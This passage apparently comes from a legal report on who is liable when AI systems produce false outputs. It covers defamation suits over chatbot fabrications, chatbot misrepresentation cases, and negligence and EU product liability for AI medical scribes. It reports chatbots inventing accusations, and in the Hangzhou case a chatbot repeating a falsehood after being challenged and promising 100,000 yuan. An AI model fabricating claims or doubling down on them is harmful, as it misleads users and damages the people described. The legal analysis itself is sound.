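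In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At three minutes per lookup, those checks would take 3, 9 or 27 minutes per draft. People may not find errors at the same rates, but a rule that requires one quick look at the source could still leave most errors in place.

Making people more suspicious of everything can also increase errors. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their rejections caused about twice as many errors as they prevented. A better design would direct attention to doubtful passages, link each one to the relevant seconds of audio or part of the image, and require a few random checks of unmarked text.

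Employers could also plant known errors in some drafts to measure how many their reviewers catch. The planted errors might keep reviewers alert, as a visible failure briefly did in *Looks Fine to Me*. The software would have to remove every planted error before anyone filed the record.

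## Who is liable for false statements and promises made by a model?

If reviewers miss a false output, the person it describes may be able to sue for defamation if it damages their reputation, and someone misled by relying on it may be able to sue for negligent misrepresentation. The leading rulings on both claims concern text, and none decides who is liable for a false picture or transcript.

### What a claimant has to prove

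A defamation claimant usually has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, and that the statement was damaging to their reputation. American law also requires fault. A private person generally has to prove that the defendant was careless. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

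To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation in Canada, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them untrue or misleading information. The claimant also has to prove that they reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result.

If a clinic's chatbot falsely states that a rival surgeon has lost his licence, the surgeon could sue for defamation. If the chatbot falsely states that the clinic's own surgeon is a specialist, a patient who paid for an operation on that basis could sue for misrepresentation.

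### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised passages that Riehl pasted in. When he supplied only a link to the document, it first answered that it could not retrieve documents. After Riehl kept trying, it produced a fabricated summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl knew the real lawsuit and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

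Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence but before a trial. The court gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself:

- **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's message about the link, OpenAI's disclaimers and Riehl's experience of invented answers.
- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice.
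- **No harm.** Walters conceded that he had suffered none. He had also never asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can receive punitive damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman considers the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. He also observes that OpenAI, as the dominant company, largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it, and that smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard. A better test would be a case in which an employer believed a model's false accusation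 and fired someone over it.

### Two cases against Google that can proceed

In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams allowed a defamation case against Google to go ahead in Delaware (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 statements that he alleges Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a criminal conviction for assault and involvement in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of them are true. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's claim about the Capitol attack but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

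Google asked Adams to dismiss the case on the grounds that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the claimant's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Adams found that he could:

- **Publication.** Starbuck alleges that two people approached him about false claims they had read. He also alleges that Google's AI itself put the number of users who had received false information about him at 2,843,917.
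- **Actual malice.** He alleges that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. He adds that the AI "admitted" to a deliberate bias against him.
- **Harm.** He describes fear of attacks on himself and his family. Emotional distress is enough under the law of Tennessee, where he lives, and Google did not argue that the claim failed under Delaware law.

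The AI's user count and admission are probably poor evidence, since both may be further hallucinations. Adams accepted only that they could be true, and the parties can now investigate whether they are.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished that case because the Georgia court had evidence about the disclaimers and the reader, while she had no evidence of what Google's disclaimers said or who had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Adams did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can.

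A federal case in Illinois raises similar questions about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. The plaintiff, James Keene, alleges that in May 2025 an overview stated he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Google had pointed to a warning that AI "may include mistakes", but the judge found that the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared.

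Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026, although he had complained in May 2025 and Google had privately apologised. He also has to prove actual malice. Neither he nor Starbuck has yet proved his allegations in court.

### Google's own words in Munich

A German court went further in a case brought by two related publishing companies. When a user entered one publisher's trading name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, listed the supposed tricks, and advised readers what to do. The model had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected them.

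On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The judges gave four reasons for not applying this rule to AI Overviews:

1. The overview used its own words and structure, and included accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. It was therefore Google's own statement.
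2. Google alone controls the AI and can compare an overview with the pages it draws on.
3. People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI Overviews.
4. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the accusations.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that users' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. German press law takes the same approach to front-page text that readers can understand without opening the paper. The overview itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

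The publishers had complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and Google asked for more information three weeks later. The judges suggested that a duty to check might begin only with such a notice, but did not have to decide this because Google had received one.

The order is interim and awards no damages. Google called the decision "not yet final" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Xpert.Digital quotes a plan to appeal, presumably Google's.

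Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg that support the same conclusion. However, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, another German court dismissed a surgeon's similar claim but accepted that Google could be liable in principle.

### An airline's chatbot and a clinic's chatbot

The best-known ruling on misrepresentation by a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the answer, did not allow applications after travel.

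Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot was probably not a generative model, since the conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the software produced the answer.

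The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026 under the law on misleading advertising. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments, and its two managing directors work there as doctors. When a user asked the company's chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered an appointment, although neither had any specialist qualification. In another answer, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine", a title that doesn't exist.

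Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained no such claim, but the judges treated the answers as the company's own conduct. They reasoned that Aesthetify had enough control because, after a consumer association complained, it had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The company also argued that users know AI makes mistakes and would read the doctors' accurate profiles, but the consumer association won in full.

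The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 for the warning letter. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may indicate a trend towards holding companies "strictly liable" for their chatbots. This overstates *Moffatt*, because the tribunal found that the company had not taken reasonable care. The firm also describes California's AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

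### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a more lenient view of a promise made by a general-purpose chatbot. A user named Liang asked about a university, and the chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

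The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court reasoned that an AI cannot make a binding promise itself because it has no legal personality. The court also found that the provider had not used the AI to communicate an intention to pay compensation, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer.

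The court also decided that Liang had to prove fault, because it considered the chatbot a service and not a product. It divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

- The provider must review illegal or harmful content strictly, but it does not have to guarantee that every other answer is accurate.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and add specific warnings to professional questions that affect people's safety or property.
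- It must use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry. Healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship require more.

The provider had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and presented evidence of several layers of safeguards. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, Liang also failed to prove any harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

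The Hangzhou case conflicts with *Moffatt* less than it seems to, because the facts differ. Air Canada's chatbot answered an ordinary question about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt bought tickets because of the answer. The Hangzhou chatbot made a highly unusual offer in a conversation about something else, and Liang lost nothing. A case in which a chatbot misstated the price of its provider's subscription would be closer to *Moffatt*.

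### How the rulings compare

| Case | Whose statement? | Effect of a warning | Effect of notice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Court judged OpenAI by the standards of a publisher | Helped OpenAI | No retraction request, so no punitive damages | Walters conceded none |
| *Starbuck* | Undecided | Undecided | May help to prove actual malice | Alleged distress is enough for now |
| Munich | Google's | Links to sources were no defence | Google had notice; court left open whether it was necessary | Damage to business reputation |
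| *Moffatt* | Air Canada's | Link to the correct policy was no defence | Not at issue | Financial loss |
| Hamm | The clinic's | Users' general knowledge of AI errors was no defence | Later correction did not end the claim | No individual loss needed |
| Hangzhou | Promise did not bind the provider | Helped the provider | User's corrections in the chat did not establish fault | Actual harm required, none proved |

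Some of these differences come from what the claimants asked for. The Munich publishers and the consumer association in Hamm wanted the false claims to stop, and German courts can order this without proof of fault. If the publishers sued Google for damages, they would generally have to prove fault. The Munich ruling therefore does not directly contradict *Walters* on carelessness, though the two courts disagree about how much checking to expect of a reader.

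Warnings make more sense as a defence when the user sues than when the person defamed does. Liang saw the warnings and could decide how far to trust the chatbot. Walters and the Munich publishers couldn't, because other people were reading the statements about them. In their cases, a warning matters only if it changes what those readers believe, and the experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether general disclaimers do that. A court should probably ask where the warning appeared and what it said, as Adams intends to do once she has the evidence.

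Reporting an error to the company matters most for public figures in the United States, who can hardly prove that the company knew of the error if nobody had reported it. The report also has to reach the people responsible for the publication, because the claimant must eventually prove that they acted with actual malice. Adams declined to rule out that Google's legal department includes such people.

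It is harder to know what a company must do after a complaint. A newspaper can delete a false sentence from its website, but a model may generate the same accusation again in different words. By the time of the Munich hearing, the overview had changed and now warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not given a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old claims.

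### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies another possible defence. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. The law counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

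AI companies can argue that a model's output comes from other people's text and the user's prompt, and that a summary resembles the automatic excerpts in search results, which American courts have protected. The opposing argument is that the model composes new sentences, so a court could not attribute an invented accusation to anyone else. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect content an AI generates, but his remark was not a ruling. Two of the law's original sponsors have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

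Whether Section 230 protects against liability for a model's false statements remains unsettled. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds, and Adams does not mention Section 230 in *Starbuck*. The defence looks strongest when a model accurately repeats a false claim from a web page and weakest when the claim appears in none of its sources. The Munich judges made a similar distinction under German law.

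The same company supplies Grok and runs the social network X. In a case over an image that Grok altered and a user posted on X, Section 230 might protect the company as the host of the post but not as the creator of the image.

### An invented face

The rulings above concern only words, so the applications to other media below are this report's own analysis. When Grok "unmasked" the immigration agent in Minneapolis, it generated a face that appeared in no source. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that face would be the provider's own content. But the picture could defame someone only if viewers connected the face with a real person.

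Steven Grove, the gun shop owner whom people wrongly accused, would have to show that viewers understood the posts to be about him. The name identified him more clearly than the face did, but the name may not have come from Grok. He may therefore have a stronger claim against whoever added the name to the picture.

The person who asked Grok to remove the mask knew that the camera had not recorded the face and so, like Riehl, had good reason to doubt the output. People who saw copies on social media may not have seen the request or any warning in the app. A disclaimer under the chat window would do little to warn them, but a visible label in the picture would stay on copies unless someone cropped it out.

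Notice would also have a different effect when a model generates a false face. Aesthetify could stop its chatbot's false answers by blocking one word, but a word filter cannot detect a false face. The model's provider could block requests to unmask people, and continuing to allow them after a complaint would be evidence of carelessness.

### A misidentified photograph

Grok's claim that the Gaza photograph came from Yemen is closer to the existing cases because the output was text. But a false statement about where a photograph was taken is not obviously a statement about the French politician who posted it. He would have to persuade a court that readers understood Grok's claim as accusing him of dishonesty.

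A claim would be more straightforward if a model, given a photograph of a shopper, wrongly identified her as a convicted thief. The output would be a damaging factual statement about a recognisable person. If a shop's security guard read it and believed it, the provider could not easily rely on the reasoning in *Walters*, where the only person who read the output did not believe it.

A correction typed into a chat, as in the Gaza case, may never reach an employee, so it would be weak evidence of what the company knew. A written complaint that includes the picture, the question and the answer would be stronger evidence.

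### A false line in a transcript

The Australian woman whose medical letter wrongly mentioned psychedelic mushrooms might have a claim against the specialist, who signed the letter and sent it to someone else. By analogy with the Hamm judgment, the letter would be his statement even though software drafted it. However, many legal systems protect statements that professionals exchange in good faith, which could defeat a defamation claim. Negligent misrepresentation is also a poor fit because she did not rely on the false sentence herself. She would probably have to prove that the error damaged her compensation case as well.

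The scribe's provider could argue that it instructed doctors to check every note. Although the patient never saw those instructions, a court might rely on them to find the doctor responsible for the final text. However, the Munich judges expected Google to compare its overviews with their sources, and a provider that keeps the recording could likewise compare each line of a transcript with the audio. The Hangzhou court would also expect stronger safeguards from a healthcare product than from a general chatbot.

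## Who is liable when a wrong output causes injury or loss?

A patient injured because of a wrong medical record would usually sue for negligence or under product liability law. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" during a consultation, the hospital's AI scribe writes "fifty", and the doctor signs the note without noticing. A month later, a second doctor renews the prescription from the note. The patient takes too much of a blood pressure drug, faints and breaks a hip.

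Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes, though such lawsuits can take years to emerge. A court would therefore have to apply rules that predate the technology.

### The doctor's duty to review

A negligence claim is fault-based, so the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Unutzer, in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, lists what an American patient typically has to prove against a doctor:

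- **Duty.** The doctor owed the patient a duty of care. Courts have held that this includes keeping competent medical records.
- **Breach.** The doctor fell below the professional standard.
- **Causation.** The breach caused the injury.
- **Damage.** The patient suffered a loss that the law recognises.

The doctor can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Federal Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign the record, whoever or whatever drafted it.

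Still, a wrong number in a signed note does not prove negligence. An expert witness would have to explain whether a careful doctor would have caught it. The doctor should probably have noticed if 50 mg is far above the usual maximum, but the error is easier to excuse if that is an ordinary dose for other patients.

The first doctor could also argue that the second doctor should have checked the earlier prescription. Courts usually still hold the first person liable if the second person's mistake was foreseeable, and they may divide the damages between the two. This mistake was foreseeable because doctors routinely rely on each other's notes.

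Unutzer considers the risk of liability low for any one note, because the scribe must make a serious error, the doctor must miss it, the note must fall below the professional standard, and the patient must be harmed. But the total risk grows with the number of notes. By the earlier estimate, 25,600 notes in a million might stay wrong after review. If one in a thousand of those injured someone, there would be about 26 injuries per million notes.

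### The hospital's own mistakes

In many countries, employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the patient could sue the hospital for the doctor's mistake. This is harder in the United States when the doctor is an independent contractor.

The hospital may also have been careless itself. Using a scribe is hardly careless in itself, since *Who's really liable when your AI scribe makes a mistake?* (Payerchin, 2026) describes scribes as near-standard equipment in primary care. The patient would look instead at how the hospital introduced and supervised the product. Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive recommend a pilot, central approval of products, prompts to confirm doses, and audits that continue after the pilot. A hospital that did none of this would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

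The doctors' timetable matters too. Clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes to review each draft, and at that rate 25 notes would take almost two hours. If the hospital left half an hour for it, the patient could argue that doctors did not have enough time to follow the hospital's policy of careful review.

### Is a hallucination a foreseeable risk?

To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the vendor designed, tested or described the scribe carelessly. The vendor might reply that hallucinations are random and unpredictable.

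Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that hallucination is a foreseeable engineering risk. They use a very simple language model with a single attention head and represent each kind of content by a pair of numbers: (0.8, 0) for correct legal analysis and (0.9, 0.5) for a fabrication. The model combines the text so far into a weighted average (x, y). It then multiplies each kind of content's numbers by x and y, adds the results, and picks the highest total. A fabrication beats correct analysis when

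0.9x + 0.5y > 0.8x, which means 0.1x > −0.5y.

In their example, the facts of the case and an unsettled legal question make y negative, which at first favours correct analysis. Each correct passage then makes x larger relative to y. After six correct passages, the model switches to an invented court case. A lawyer who checked only the first few passages would have found no errors.

The result depends on the chosen numbers. A fabrication with the pair (0.7, 0.5) could never beat correct analysis while x is positive and y is negative. The example therefore shows that a sudden switch is possible, but not that commercial scribes behave this way. Restrepo and colleagues call the model an intentional simplification.

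A company can foresee an error without being able to predict when it will happen, so the legal argument doesn't depend on the model. Published tests had already found wrong drugs and invented findings in AI scribes' notes.

Courts have treated lawyers similarly when the wrong output was text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge sanctioned lawyers for filing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented and then vouching for them. Restrepo and colleagues also cite *Coomer v. Lindell*, in which a judge identified nearly thirty defective citations in one brief.

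### Foreseeable but not unreasonable

The main objection is that a company can foresee an error and still act reasonably. The Georgia court in *Walters* reasoned in this way.

In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 notes a year, wrong doses injure ten patients at an average loss of $50,000, and staff time costs $150 an hour. The numbers of injuries prevented are also invented.

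| Precaution | Cost per year | Injuries prevented | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second prompt to confirm the dose in each note | $41,700 | 5 | $250,000 |
| Second person listens to every 15-minute recording | $3,750,000 | 9 | $450,000 |

By this test, the hospital would be careless if it left out the prompt, but not if it left out the second listener, even though it could foresee that some errors would get through. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly. In malpractice cases they mostly ask what competent professionals do, so leaving out a precaution becomes harder to defend as more hospitals adopt it.

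### Strict liability and American software

Under strict product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, but would have to prove that the scribe was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Many American states consider a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, so proving a defect there involves much of the same weighing of costs and benefits as proving carelessness.

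American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, but suggested that it might cover software that fails to do what it was designed for.

More recently, courts have separated a system's design from what it expresses. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot's design proceed, but not claims over its ideas and expressions. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, cited by Restrepo and colleagues, a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design survive a motion to dismiss. Neither court decided that the product was defective.

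Our patient should therefore argue that the defect is in how the scribe turns speech into notes. The vendor would answer that "50 mg" is information, like a sentence in the mushroom book. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the scribe was supposed to record what the doctor said and failed to do so.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) settles part of this dispute by listing software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer, as does a hospital that sells an AI scribe under its own name.

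However, the recitals state that information is not a product, and they exclude the content of files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that this mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

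A wrong dose in a note resembles the wrong time in the newspaper, except that the AI scribe generates the dose by running, while the newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote. The recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which supports the patient's claim. No court has yet decided how to distinguish software from information when a generative model writes the text.

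The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. The patient could claim for the broken hip, including lost wages, but a customer like Moffatt, who paid too much for a plane ticket, would need another kind of claim.

### What makes a scribe defective?

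A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it keeps learning after release.

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough to protect the vendor. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make through lack of concentration. Their example is a machine operator, but a tired doctor who signs a note without reading it closely is similar.

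The doctor's carelessness would not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient either. The directive lets a court reduce damages if the injured person was at fault, but not if somebody else was. The vendor would have to pay in full and then try to recover a share from the hospital.

A wrong word does not necessarily make a scribe defective, because the public may not expect perfect transcription, particularly of similar-sounding words such as "fifteen" and "fifty". The patient's case would be stronger if the scribe often got doses wrong, or if it presented an unclear number without marking it as doubtful.

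### Proving a defect nobody can see

The patient would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once a claim is plausible, the directive allows a court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It also tells courts to presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
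- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

A fourth rule applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals state that a claimant can qualify for this rule without explaining how an AI system works.

These presumptions could matter a great deal in some countries. Bird & Bird's *Has the revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof* cites a 2021 judgment from Barcelona that required claimants to prove causation "conclusively" and not by probabilities. The vendor can still rebut every presumption, for example with a recording of the doctor saying "fifty".

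The rule on obvious malfunctions might apply to a mirage. If an app reports that a mole is harmless when it never received the photograph, a court could find the malfunction obvious without expert evidence. The user would still have to show that the malfunction caused the injury, perhaps with evidence that an earlier appointment would have led to successful treatment.

Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence will be difficult to argue for hallucination in general, because researchers have published so much about it. It might work for an unusual error that no existing test could have found.

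### Which products, and in which countries?

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

A scribe bought in 2025 could still come under the new rules after an update. Under the recitals, software counts as newly placed on the market when an update, or an AI system's continued learning, substantially modifies it. Where product safety law sets no test for this, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also affects the hazard. Replacing a scribe's language model might meet that test, but fixing a spelling error would not.

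EU directives take effect through national laws. By August 2026, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany passed its law in October. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older national law.

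The national laws will also differ slightly. Finland does not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the rule on excessive difficulty. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that wording.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

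The revised directive does not help the patient prove that the doctor or hospital was careless. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and gives our patient no general right to compensation. Negligence claims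 therefore remain a matter for national law.

### Duties to be accurate

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act also requires automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee the system.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until they apply, our patient cannot rely on a breach of these duties to create a presumption of defect.

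Many AI scribes may never fall under the rules for high-risk systems, because medical software generally counts as high-risk only if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis or dose may need one, but a scribe that only records the conversation may not be a medical device. American law similarly excludes some record-keeping software from its definition of a medical device. A product that no device regulator has examined can therefore put a dangerous error into a patient's notes.

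The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A wrong dose in a named patient's record is inaccurate personal data even if nobody acts on it. If the error harms the patient, they can also claim compensation under the GDPR.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how regulators apply this duty to generative models. Sweden's authority, for example, recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. The paper also warns against relying too much on accuracy, because users can come to trust a more accurate system blindly. The experiments on rare errors and weaker checking make that concern reasonable, but it is a reason to add other safeguards rather than to accept more wrong doses.

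### An advertised rate of one in 100,000

In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled a case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

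Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that whenever it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them. The settlement concerned written summaries, but a company that advertises an error rate for transcripts or scans could face the same objection.

A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe".

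Our patient could use the vendor's advertising in a claim without having read it, because an impressive advertised rate entitles people to expect a safer product. The hospital might have a separate claim against the vendor if a false figure led it to buy the scribe.

### How contracts and insurance shift the loss

A vendor's contract with a hospital often limits what the vendor has to pay and makes the hospital responsible for checking every note. Suppose the patient's damages are €400,000 and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which are €60,000. If the patient sues the hospital and wins, the hospital can recover at most €60,000 from the vendor and has to pay the other €340,000 itself.

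The cap does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it, and the directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. In the EU, the patient could therefore claim the full €400,000 from the vendor. The contract would affect only how much of that sum the vendor could recover from the hospital.

Contracts matter more when the loss is purely financial, because the directive does not cover such losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

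Insurance may not cover these losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, written by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. One version excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use them, so two hospitals with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

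Doctors usually have separate malpractice insurance, which these exclusions do not change. But a vendor may depend on a policy for professional errors, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for such policies. If an uninsured start-up cannot pay a judgment against it, the judgment is worth little to the patient. A hospital should therefore ask to see the vendor's policy before signing a contract.

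Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI errors. Policies that the start-up Armilla launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025 can pay when a system performs much worse than it did at first, for instance if its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. They might not pay for errors within the original 5%, which could include our patient's wrong dose.

### Logs, error rates and safeguards as evidence

As with police reports, comparing the recording with the first draft would show whether the software introduced the error. A log of how the doctor handled the draft would also help. A log entry showing that the doctor signed a two-page note after eight seconds would be evidence against the doctor. If the software had marked the dose as uncertain, that would also weaken the doctor's position and strengthen the vendor's.

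Running the scribe again would not replace a missing draft, because it can produce a different note each time. Vendors may also delete recordings quickly to protect patients' privacy, possibly before our patient fell ill a month later. The recitals allow courts to presume a defect if a product lacks the logging that the law requires, but this does not help where no law required a log. Hospitals could reduce the problem by keeping recordings for a fixed period, and for longer once someone reports an injury.

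Error rates matter mainly as evidence of what an organisation knew. If a hospital's audit found wrong doses in 2% of notes and the hospital changed nothing, the audit would be damaging evidence against it. This could tempt hospitals not to measure errors, but a court might consider that careless too, because published studies have already reported the problem.

Available safeguards are relevant to both negligence and design-defect claims. The patient could point to a prompt that asks doctors to confirm each dose, or a link from the number in the note to the matching seconds of audio. But the safeguard must address the error that occurred, and a silence detector would not have prevented the "fifty" error. The patient would also have to address the safeguard's possible side effects, such as the lost speech and extra errors that some changes to Whisper caused.

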